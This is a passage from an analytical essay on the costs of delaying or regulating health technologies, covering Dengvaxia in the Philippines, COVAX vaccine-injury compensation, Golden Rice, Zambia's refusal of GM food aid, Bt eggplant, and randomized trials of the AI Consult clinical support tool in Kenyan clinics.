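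The timing makes many of the early allegations doubtful. In the trials, the extra risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, and the first Filipino schoolchildren reached that point only in April 2018. In February 2018 a panel of doctors from the Philippine General Hospital reported on 14 deaths. It found that three of the children had died of dengue despite vaccination. The vaccine may have failed to protect two of them, but that would not necessarily mean it made their illness worse. Many other deaths were never properly evaluated, according to Hoe Nam Leong, a doctor from Singapore, whose talk appears in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*.

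The prosecutions have not settled the question either. In October 2026 the Sandiganbayan, the country's anti-corruption court, acquitted former health secretary Janette Garin and several other officials of graft and misuse of public funds, according to *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case* (Laqui, 2026). That case concerned the purchase of the vaccine, not its effects on children. In December, doctors including Garin filed perjury complaints against Tony Leachon, a health reform campaigner, over his testimony about Dengvaxia, according to *Doctors file perjury raps vs Tony Leachon over Dengvaxia testimony* (Laqui, 2026). *Latest science on Dengvaxia* (Lo, 2026) observed that the dispute was still leading to new court cases nine years after the suspension.

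### Lost confidence and the measles outbreaks

The fall in confidence is much better documented than the deaths. In 2015 the Philippines ranked among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines. The Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group, surveyed Filipinos in 2015 and 2018. Over that period, the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found a partial recovery by 2019. But false claims about vaccines still spread widely during a 2026 campaign that reached more than seven million Filipinos, according to Arab News' *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (2026).

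Several researchers blame the scare for later outbreaks of measles and polio. According to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, vaccination rates plummeted after Sanofi's announcement, which made the outbreaks more likely. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers near Manila, gives the same account. The order of events fits this explanation, and parents who distrust vaccines have an obvious reason not to vaccinate their children.

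But the country's measles protection was already weak. Coverage with the first dose fell from above 80% in 2008 to below 70% in 2017, and nearly all of that fall came before the announcement. Outbreaks depend on all the children who missed injections over several years, so the scare can explain at most part of them. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* also points to staff shortages and the difficulty of supplying vaccines across thousands of islands. The scare probably made the outbreaks larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

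### Whether the early user paid for everyone's learning

A common reading of this history is that the first country to use a new product suffers harm that others learn from, especially if its monitoring is weak. The Philippines certainly did. Its government had to explain to hundreds of thousands of parents why their children had not been tested before vaccination. Governments that considered the vaccine later knew to test people first.

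However, Sanofi's trials revealed the danger, and they would have done so in November 2017 even if no Filipino school had taken part in the vaccination programme. Better local monitoring could hardly have found it sooner, because the programme was only 19 months old and the extra risk takes about two years to appear. Relying on a foreign regulator would not have helped either, because no regulator had the missing blood samples. If the government had waited for the finding, it would have avoided causing about 250 severe cases but given up the chance to prevent 2,500.

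Monitoring would have been more useful once the scare began, because officials then needed to know what each child had died of. In Cebu, researchers took blood from 2,996 children before vaccination in 2017 and followed them for five years, according to *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children*. A similar study in the first schools in 2016 would have given doctors and families some evidence to argue from.

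### Whether screening would have kept the benefit

Others conclude that the mistake was vaccinating children without testing them or warning their parents. The European Medicines Agency's *Dengvaxia EPAR product information* now requires proof of an earlier infection, from medical records or a blood test, before vaccination.

If a test detected 80% of previously infected children and misidentified 5% of the others as previously infected, vaccinating only those who tested positive would prevent 239 severe cases per 100,000 children and cause one or two. Vaccinating every child would prevent 299 and cause 30. Total severe cases would still be higher with screening, at 141 compared with 110, because the test would miss 17,000 children whom the vaccine could have protected. In a population with this much dengue, screening lowers the total only if the test detects more than about 90% of previously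 infected children.

A government that cared only about the total might therefore have skipped screening. But a programme that parents trust can run for decades, and this one lasted less than two years. Screening also fits Bhan and Green's principle of choosing the least harmful way to reach a goal. The main objection to it is practical. Flasche and colleagues warn that screening adds cost and is hard to organise. In 2016 it would have meant drawing blood from about a million children.

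The health department would have done less damage by telling parents that the vaccine might be risky for a child who had never caught dengue, and that scientists disagreed about the risk. Some parents would have refused the vaccine. For the rest, Sanofi's announcement would have confirmed a risk they already knew about. Nobody can show that this would have preserved their trust, but it would have made it harder to accuse officials of hiding something.

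### The COVAX compensation scheme

If the dengue vaccine had harmed a child, the family would have had to prove it in court. A few years later, international agencies tried to offer a simpler way to get compensation for harm from COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, a programme to share those vaccines between countries, set up a no-fault compensation scheme for 92 poorer economies, including the Philippines. Under a no-fault scheme, claimants have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that anyone did anything wrong.

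The scheme pays for permanent impairment or death. WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* gives the formula as

payment = average income in the country (GDP per person) × 12 × harm factor

The harm factor is 1 for a death and ranges from 0.1 to 1.5 for an impairment. The heirs of someone who died would receive $48,000 in a country with an average income of $4,000, and $6,000 in a country with an average income of $500. In every country, the scheme also pays $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days. Insurance of up to $150 million supports the payments, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*.

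Very few people have used the COVAX no-fault compensation scheme. *NFCS for Vaccine injuries* (Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod, 2026), a study funded by the drug industry, reports that COVAX delivered 1.75 billion doses and that the scheme had received 172 claims or enquiries by the end of May 2024. Only 23 of these concerned a COVAX vaccine, which is one for every 76 million doses. If one dose in a million had caused a lasting injury, 1,750 people would have been eligible. There is no public total for payments, and the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* could not establish whether the scheme publishes reports on its claims and finances. Applications close in June 2027.

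Lack of awareness probably explains much of this. A parallel African Union scheme had received no applications by February 2024. Jamaica belonged to that scheme, but a newspaper there reported the health minister as saying that the country had no compensation programme. Estonia, by contrast, which ran a publicity campaign and let people claim by pressing a button in their online health records, had a high rate of claims.

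The COVAX scheme also protects manufacturers, because people who use it cannot sue. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* reports that several people involved in COVAX said lower legal risk had encouraged companies to take part. That may have brought vaccines to poorer countries sooner. But a fund that receives 23 relevant claims gives a company little financial reason to look for faults.

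A scheme like this might not have helped many Dengvaxia families even if it had covered them. A child who recovered fully would have had no claim. For the others, COVAX's rules require that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. If a vaccinated child got severe dengue and nobody knew whether she had caught dengue before vaccination, the chance that the vaccine was responsible was about 28%, so her claim would fail. If a blood sample from before vaccination showed that she had never caught dengue, the chance would rise to 57%, and her claim could succeed. Taiwan's scheme for COVID-19 vaccines partly addresses this problem by paying a smaller sum when reviewers cannot determine the cause.

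## Genetically modified crops in Asia and Africa

Dengvaxia's critics and defenders had trial results to argue over. The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, is instead largely about benefits that people might have had if governments had allowed the crops sooner. Supporters of the crops say that caution has deprived poor countries of millions of years of healthy life. Checking that claim requires estimating what farmers would have planted and what families would have eaten without the rules.

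### Golden Rice and vitamin A deficiency

Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind, and are more likely to die of infections such as measles. An often-repeated estimate is that the deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency is common where poor families eat little besides rice. The body can make vitamin A from beta-carotene, a pigment that rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain.

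In 1999 scientists developed a prototype of Golden Rice, which has added genes that restart the production of beta-carotene in the grain and turn it yellow. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of it a day. This figure was for a child who got no vitamin A from any other source, and for the early rice, which had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Later versions have up to 35 micrograms per gram. Greenpeace also argued that governments had cheaper remedies, such as vitamin capsules and fortified food.

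### The estimate for India

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), which calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because it had not introduced Golden Rice in 2002.

They started from an earlier study that put India's yearly loss from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million healthy life-years, a measure that counts both early deaths and years of illness or disability. They used a pessimistic scenario from the same research, in which the rice would save about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9% of that loss. They assumed that farmers would adopt the seed slowly at first, then quickly, until adoption leveled off. They then converted the benefits into a constant yearly average that continues forever.

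The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. If India had introduced the rice in 2002, it would have saved 5.567 million life-years over all future time. This total discounts later years by 3% a year, so a life-year saved in 2012 counts for about three-quarters of one saved in 2002.
2. If India introduced it in 2012 instead, every saving would come ten years later. The extra discounting multiplies the total by 0.744, which gives 4.142 million.
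3. The difference is 1.425 million life-years. Without discounting it is 2.041 million.

The arithmetic is correct, and the assumed benefit is modest. But Wesseler and Zilberman misleadingly describe the result as life-years lost "over the past decade". By their own account, few farmers would have grown the rice in its early years, so much of the loss from a ten-year delay would come after 2012, when adoption was still ten years behind where it might have been.

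Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to be worthwhile. They valued a life-year at $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion to India after costs. They assumed that the government feared some irreversible harm, saw a 50% chance that the fear was groundless, and expected to find out in about ten years. Under those assumptions, waiting makes sense only if the feared harm exceeds 61% of the rice's value, or $1.7 billion. They treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

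The size of that fear, however, was inferred from India's lack of Golden Rice rather than observed. That lack is evidence about the opposition only if India had a finished rice to approve.

### Whether the rice was ready

Stone and Glover (2017), an anthropologist and a researcher on farming technology, think it was not. Their paper *Disembedding grain* follows the breeding work in the Philippines, the country closest to releasing the rice. The first seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) near Manila in January 2001. They were a type of rice common in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties that Asian farmers grow.

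By 2003 they had a version in a popular Asian variety, and the first harvest from an open field came in 2004. In 2008 IRRI was testing nine different insertions of the genes, because where the genes land in the plant's DNA can affect how it grows. From 2011 to 2013 it tested the most promising insertion, GR2R, in the field. More than 14 years after the seeds arrived, the best lines still yielded less than the same rice without the added genes. Stone and Glover concluded that the rice was not ready and would not be for at least several years.

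Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers, and that regulation was one reason the breeding was slow. Regulators approve one insertion at a time, and each approval is expensive. Breeders therefore have to choose a single insertion and cross it into one variety after another, instead of putting the genes directly into many varieties at once and keeping whichever grows best.

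That is a good reply to anyone who treats breeding and regulation as entirely separate causes, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date. Researchers first reported rice with a high beta-carotene content in 2005, so a 2002 release would have used a much weaker product. An earlier IRRI variety, the high-iron rice IR-68144, also had problems, even without GM rules. Breeders produced it by ordinary crossing, and Filipino farmers eventually received it under a special designation for lower-yielding rices with unusual traits. It yielded poorly, pests and diseases attacked it, and its iron content varied by place and season.

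The table recalculates the loss up to 2012 for later starting dates, leaving the rest of the economists' method unchanged.

| When India could have had a usable rice without the extra rules | Delay due to the rules, up to 2012 | Healthy life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 years | 1,425,000 |
| 2007 | 5 years | 660,000 |
| 2010 | 2 years | 252,000 |
| 2012 or later | none | 0 |

Other remedies could reduce the loss further. In the Philippines, where the government ran supplement programmes and required food companies to fortify common foods, the share of children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008. If such measures had halved the deficiency in India and the rice had been ready in 2007, the loss would be about 330,000 life-years, less than a quarter of the published figure. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan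 Africa despite those remedies, which is why they chose India as their example.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out effects such as stunted growth, and a more optimistic scenario would raise the benefit several times. But the evidence that Golden Rice works in deficient children is thin. Wesseler and Zilberman cited a 2012 feeding study in which half a cup of the rice a day supplied about 60% of a Chinese child's recommended vitamin A. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because its researchers could not show that they had proper ethical approval and consent. The children in the study also ate balanced meals containing fat, which the body needs to absorb the vitamin, while the children most at risk of deficiency often get little fat.

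### Approval and the courts in the Philippines

In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial growing of Golden Rice. The registered variety carries the GR2E insertion rather than GR2R, which had looked most promising a decade earlier. It is much harder to argue that the rice was still unfinished after that permit.

Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, went to court against Golden Rice and a GM eggplant. They asked for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals sided with them on 17 April 2024. It revoked the Golden Rice permit, according to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which developed the local version with IRRI. Rappler reported that the order would stand until government agencies "submit proof of safety and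 compliance with all legal requirements".

This is a clear case of strict precaution, because the product's backers bear the burden of proof. The Inquirer reported that the court relied on a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase, but requiring certainty before anyone may plant a crop is much stricter than the Rio principle, because no crop, modified or not, could meet that requirement.

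In August 2024 the court narrowed its order but kept the ban on growing the two crops. The government had objected that a ban on importing GM maize and soya would hurt pig and poultry farmers, according to BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion*. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects that would have helped farmers adopt the crops had also stopped.

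The Philippine Supreme Court stopped the field testing, planting and importation of GM crops in December 2015 and reversed that decision in August 2016, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016). ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, has since tried to influence how judges see the subject. In autumn 2026, it and an industry association held a two-day seminar on crop biotechnology for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Judges who may have to rule on these crops would do better to learn the science from a group that does not promote them.

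Other GM crops have gone ahead. Filipino farmers grew GM maize on 741,000 hectares in early 2025. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, HIZ039, which PhilRice and IRRI designed to supply 30 to 50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. The MASIPAG network wants the government to suspend it, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). MASIPAG argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that GM seed would make farmers dependent on corporations. The objection about dependence is weaker here than usual because public institutes developed this rice. Poverty does cause malnutrition, but children who lack iron now need it before wages rise.

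The court's ban has delayed Golden Rice since April 2024. Nobody knows how many children the delay has harmed. One early study put the rice's value to the Philippines at $16 million to $88 million a year, but Stone and Glover point out that its only data on the country were a few outdated national health statistics. A permit to grow the rice would remove only one of several obstacles. Before the rice had a permit, Stone and Glover surveyed more than 115 farmers in one of the country's main rice regions. According to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, Stone concluded that there was no clear way for the rice to reach poor children, even if a company could be found to produce the seed.

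### Zambia's refusal of food aid

Delay usually does less harm than a simple estimate suggests if people can find a substitute, but in southern Africa in 2002, the substitute had to arrive before people starved.

After a failed harvest, between two and three million Zambians needed food aid. The United States offered maize. About a third of the maize American farmers planted that year was GM, and grain traders mixed it with the rest. President Levy Mwanawasa called the grain "poison" and refused it. He sent Zambian scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to investigate, and in October, after they returned, his government confirmed the refusal.

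The government gave several reasons. Zambians eat maize at most meals, so safety tests designed around American diets might have missed a harm that appears only when people eat much more of it. Farmers would probably plant some of the whole kernels, and the new genes would spread into local maize. European buyers might also reject Zambian produce.

It was reasonable to ask whether genetically modified food was safe to eat, but there was little evidence of danger. In August 2002 the UN's food and health agencies said they knew of no documented case of these foods harming anyone's health. Americans had been eating them for several years. An undocumented risk from a few months of rations should have counted for little against a known risk of starvation.

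The trade argument was stronger. The European Union had approved no new GM crop since 1998, and its shoppers were hostile to GM food. Zambia exported little ordinary maize to Europe, but it did export vegetables, including baby corn, and its organic growers had to show that their produce was free of GM material. A grower who lost a European customer would lose the same income whether or not the customer's fear was justified. As with RotaShield, caution in rich countries changed the options of people who had no say in it.

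Milling GM maize protects local seed, and therefore most of the export trade, because flour can't be planted. It also adds cost and means the food can't be stored as long. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted GM maize on the condition that it was milled first. Zambia refused even the milled grain. Concerns about seed and exports cannot explain that refusal, so it must have rested on the fear that the food was unsafe to eat.

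The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, had to remove GM maize already in the country and find other supplies. Some rations arrived late or were smaller than planned, and hungry villagers looted at least one store of the rejected grain. The mass starvation that aid workers had feared did not happen. Replacement grain arrived, the cassava that many northern households eat probably filled part of the gap, and the 2003 harvest was good.

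The refusal did harm through missed and reduced rations, though there is no reliable count of the deaths that followed from them. A family that gets its maize six weeks late has gone hungry for six weeks, and a malnourished child may die of measles or diarrhoea without anyone recording hunger as the cause. Some commentators are therefore too generous in concluding that the refusal did no harm. Others overstate the harm by counting everyone who needed food as a victim, although most of them eventually ate something else. Mwanawasa could not have known that enough replacement food would come, so he took a serious risk with other people's lives to avoid a risk that, on the evidence, was very small.

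### Whether Africa imported its caution

Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, used Zambia as a leading example in *Starved for Science* (2008). He argued that Africa had taken its caution about GM crops from Europe. Few Europeans farm and nearly all have plenty to eat, so they lose almost nothing by rejecting a crop that mainly helps farmers. They accept GM technology much more readily when they benefit from it themselves, as with insulin from modified bacteria. Africans lost far more from the same rules, because most of them then lived by farming and many were hungry.

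Paarlberg described several ways that European wariness of GM crops spread to Africa. European governments, which paid for aid programmes, were wary of funding GM research. UN programmes helped African ministries draft safety laws modelled on European ones, much as some governments are now considering EU-style AI laws. European campaign groups warned African officials about the crops, and importers of African food wanted suppliers to avoid them. When he wrote, South Africa was the only African country with an established commercial GM crop sector.

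His account explains the timing of many African laws, and he was right that well-fed people can easily underrate the value of a better harvest. But it understates African governments' role in their own decisions. In 1998 delegates from nearly every African country at a UN meeting on plant genetic resources protested against a publicity campaign by Monsanto, the American company that dominated GM seed. They objected that it used images of poor and hungry people from their countries to sell a technology they thought would make farmers less able to feed themselves. Ethiopia's Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher then led African negotiators in the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, the 2000 treaty on trade in living GM organisms, and pressed for countries' right to refuse imports.

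These officials had practical reasons to worry about who controlled seed. Many African farmers keep part of their harvest to sow the next year. A company that holds a patent on the seed can forbid this and charge for fresh seed each season. A farmer who has borrowed to buy seed may be unable to repay the loan if the rains fail. Campaigning alongside European groups doesn't show that the concern came from Europe, just as support from American seed companies doesn't show that an African scientist who favours GM crops didn't reach that view herself.

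Responses to the offer of milled grain help to separate concerns about seed and trade from fears about health. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted the food once milling removed the danger to their seed and trade, which suggests they were protecting both. Zambia's refusal fits Paarlberg's thesis better, because health fears about GM food were widespread in Europe and the scientific evidence for them was weak. But Zambia's worry about how much maize its people eat concerned the local diet, and European campaigners did not need that argument to make their case.

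Burkina Faso began growing insect-resistant GM cotton commercially in 2008, and by 2014 the crop covered well over half of its cotton fields. The plants needed less spraying, but their fibres were shorter, so the cotton sold for less. The country's cotton companies started to phase it out in 2015, a decision that had little to do with safety or European attitudes. The fibre problem would not have shown up in a European safety review or a global estimate of the benefits of GM cotton.

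### Eggplant in India and Bangladesh

India and Bangladesh offer the closest thing to a comparison between waiting and going ahead. Farmers in both countries lose much of their eggplant, known locally as brinjal, to the fruit and shoot borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the plant. Many farmers spray insecticide dozens of times a season. Mahyco, an Indian seed company partly owned by Monsanto, developed an eggplant that produces an insect-killing protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt.

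India's biotechnology regulator cleared Bt eggplant in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public hearings in seven cities and stopped the release in February 2010. He cited disagreement among scientists, a lack of independent testing, opposition from state governments and the risk to India's many native eggplant varieties. He also saw no urgent need for the crop, because India was not short of eggplant. His decision was about a particular food crop, as farmers already grew Bt cotton on most of India's cotton land.

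Bangladesh, which was poorer than India, approved four Bt eggplant varieties in October 2013. Twenty farmers planted them in early 2014, and by 2018 about 27,000 were growing them, roughly one in six of the country's eggplant farmers. The public Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute bred the varieties with American aid. It paid no royalties for the gene, which came from Mahyco, and farmers may save the seed.

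The strongest evidence on the results comes from a randomized trial that Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues ran for the International Food Policy Research Institute in the 2017–18 season. The trial included about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in the north-west. Farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages received a Bt variety, while those in the other 100 received the same variety without the added gene. Both groups received training in how to grow it. Because the plants were otherwise identical, any large difference between the groups was very probably due to the gene and to how farmers responded to it.

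The researchers reported in 2019 that Bt farmers harvested about 42% more per hectare and spent 47% less on pesticides. Their profits rose by about $400 per hectare. People in their households also reported somewhat fewer symptoms of the kind pesticides cause.

Most farmers, though, had alternatives besides the same variety without the Bt gene, and many would otherwise have planted a different eggplant that yielded more or sold better. Anthony Shelton of Cornell University, who led a project promoting the crop, and his colleagues surveyed about 400 farmers in 2019 and found that Bt growers had yields about 20% higher than growers of other varieties. Because the farmers chose their own crop, the two groups may have differed in skill or soil, which makes this figure a less reliable measure of the gene's effect. But it may still be closer than 42% to what an ordinary farmer gains by switching.

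India's loss from the moratorium depends heavily on such choices. If farmers had switched on all of the country's roughly 700,000 hectares of eggplant and gained $400 per hectare, they would have earned $280 million more a year. If only one in six had switched, as in Bangladesh after four years, the figure would be about $47 million. Both estimates ignore the lower prices that a larger harvest would bring, which would help buyers at growers' expense. They also leave out the health of farm workers, which may be the better reason to regret the moratorium.

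Ramesh's caution looks more reasonable on resistance. The borer may evolve until the Bt protein no longer kills it, and the Bangladeshi varieties rely on only one such protein. In India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, was resistant to single-protein Bt cotton in some areas by about 2010 and later became resistant to cotton with two proteins. Farmers can slow resistance by planting some ordinary eggplant nearby, where susceptible insects survive and breed. Monitoring in Bangladesh's first years of Bt cultivation found that the borer was still susceptible and did little damage to Bt plants. If resistance spreads, a benefit measured in 2018 won't last, and neighbouring farmers who never grew the crop won't get it later.

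Letting farmers save and share seed addresses the fear of corporate control, but saved seed may reach a neighbour without the ordinary seed that should accompany it, or without advice on using it. The public institute could instead provide a steady supply of good seed, but its capacity is limited. American aid had helped pay for developing and managing the crop, and the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

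### What would have happened without the rule

Each of these disputes depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is valid only if the rice was finished in 2002, and critics of Zambia who counted every hungry person assumed that no other food would come. A figure for India's eggplant farmers changes sixfold with the assumed rate of adoption. A cost-of-delay estimate is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about what would have happened without the rule. Opponents of a technology who say that a ban does no harm because capsules or better wages would solve the problem should likewise show that the capsules are reaching the children and that wages are rising.

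Estimates of the harm from regulating AI should likewise start from the date when a usable version could have reached people. Suppose a diagnostic tool works well in English, and someone estimates the yearly harm from regulation by multiplying the tool's accuracy by the number of people without a doctor. This makes the same error, because until the tool works in the patients' language and on their phones, most of that harm has other causes.

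In other respects crops are a poor guide to AI. A Bt eggplant keeps the same added gene from season to season, so trial results can stay useful to farmers and regulators for years, at least until the pest adapts. With an AI tool, the developer may already have replaced the version that was tested. An early launch is also less risky for an online AI tool than for a crop, provided that somebody notices the fault and the developer is willing to act. The developer can correct or withdraw the tool quickly, whereas nobody can recall a gene once it has spread into neighbouring fields. This advantage does not extend to AI models that people have already downloaded.

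AI tools spread without permits, as seeds sometimes do. Farmers in Gujarat were growing unapproved Bt cotton in 2001, and in 2019 officials in Haryana found Bt eggplant in a field despite the moratorium. But seed takes a season to multiply and someone has to carry it, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot in minutes. If a health ministry forbids its clinics to use an AI tool, many patients and nurses will keep using a general-purpose chatbot at home. The ban then delays only supervised use, and the benefit lost depends on how much better that would have been than what people already do on their own.

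## An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on how supervised medical AI affects patients comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2025 Penda gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes as they type.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes treating a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until an alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a sign of a heart defect and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says it is seldom wrong.

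### How the tool checks the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, describes AI Consult, which runs inside the clinics' electronic records. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives instructions that summarize Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. It returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

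- **Green** means the model found no problem, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the advice or ignore it.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. The officer has to read the warning before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda spent months adjusting when the alerts appear. In early tests the tool raised red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that officers would have begun to ignore them, so Penda made it more lenient. Officers were also reluctant to change a treatment when the advice arrived after they had explained that treatment to the patient.

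### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two comparison groups total 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

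These results are from March and April, after Penda started coaching officers to use the tool. In the first month, officers with AI Consult ignored so many red alerts that the reductions in both kinds of error were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then told each officer how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among them but stayed at 40% in the other group, where the software ran unseen in the background. Some of the improvement may be due to the coaching, and a clinic that bought only the software might get much less from it.

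OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The doctors' ratings were also rather subjective, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The study provides little evidence about patients' health. Penda's follow-up calls reached fewer than two-fifths of patients, and the share who did not feel better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

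### The randomized trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), measured the effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

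Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided which cases were treatment failures. A case counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

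Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not establish that the tool helped.

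The same six doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. The better ratings are weak evidence of better care, because a prompt from the tool can lead an officer to write a fuller note without changing the treatment much. In the Kano study of a similar tool, doctors who only read the notes saw an improvement, but doctors who had met the patients did not.

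Fewer errors may also do little for patients in the short term. Many conditions in primary care get better on their own, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The figures from Penda support this. Korom and colleagues' results imply that officers without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of their visits, yet in the later trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Most of those errors must have been harmless or caused harm that takes longer than two weeks to appear, as untreated high blood pressure does.

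### How adjustment can reverse a result

Without adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. The adjusted odds can still be lower with the tool if its patients came mostly from clinics where failures were more common anyway. A made-up example with two clinics shows how.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
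| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 130 of 5,000 (2.6%) | 120 of 5,000 (2.4%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures were more common. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing officers who work at the same clinic.

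In the Kenyan trial, the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group but only 9% in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the comparison group. If failure rates also differed between clinics, an imbalance this large could easily have reversed the result. The researchers assigned officers to groups across the whole network, whereas the 2025 study split them within each clinic, which keeps the groups more alike.

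The adjusted figure is the better guide, and adjustment was part of the trial's main analysis. But the result is less convincing because adjustment changed its direction. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, which could have affected the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

### The decision for a million visits

A health ministry still has to decide whether to use the tool. The researchers estimated from their adjusted model that it led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They put OpenAI's fees at 4 cents a patient. The table scales these results to a million visits.

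| Effect of the tool in a million visits | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures | 5,000 fewer | 13,000 fewer to 1,000 more |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | 800 fewer | 2,600 fewer to 3,400 more |
| Fees for the model | $40,000 | – |
| Spending on antibiotics | $150,000 less | $40,000 to $250,000 less |

At the best estimate, the ministry would pay $8 in fees for each failure avoided. The saving on antibiotics would more than cover the fees, although the researchers calculated it only after seeing the data. The fees are the smallest part of the cost, because the tool also needs electronic records, reliable internet and managers who coach the officers. A clinic that still uses paper would have to pay for all of that first.

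The second row is based on 17 admissions and deaths without the tool and 14 with it, far too few to show whether the tool is safe. The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, which is reassuring, but the trial can't rule out thousands of extra admissions and deaths per million visits. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of safety.

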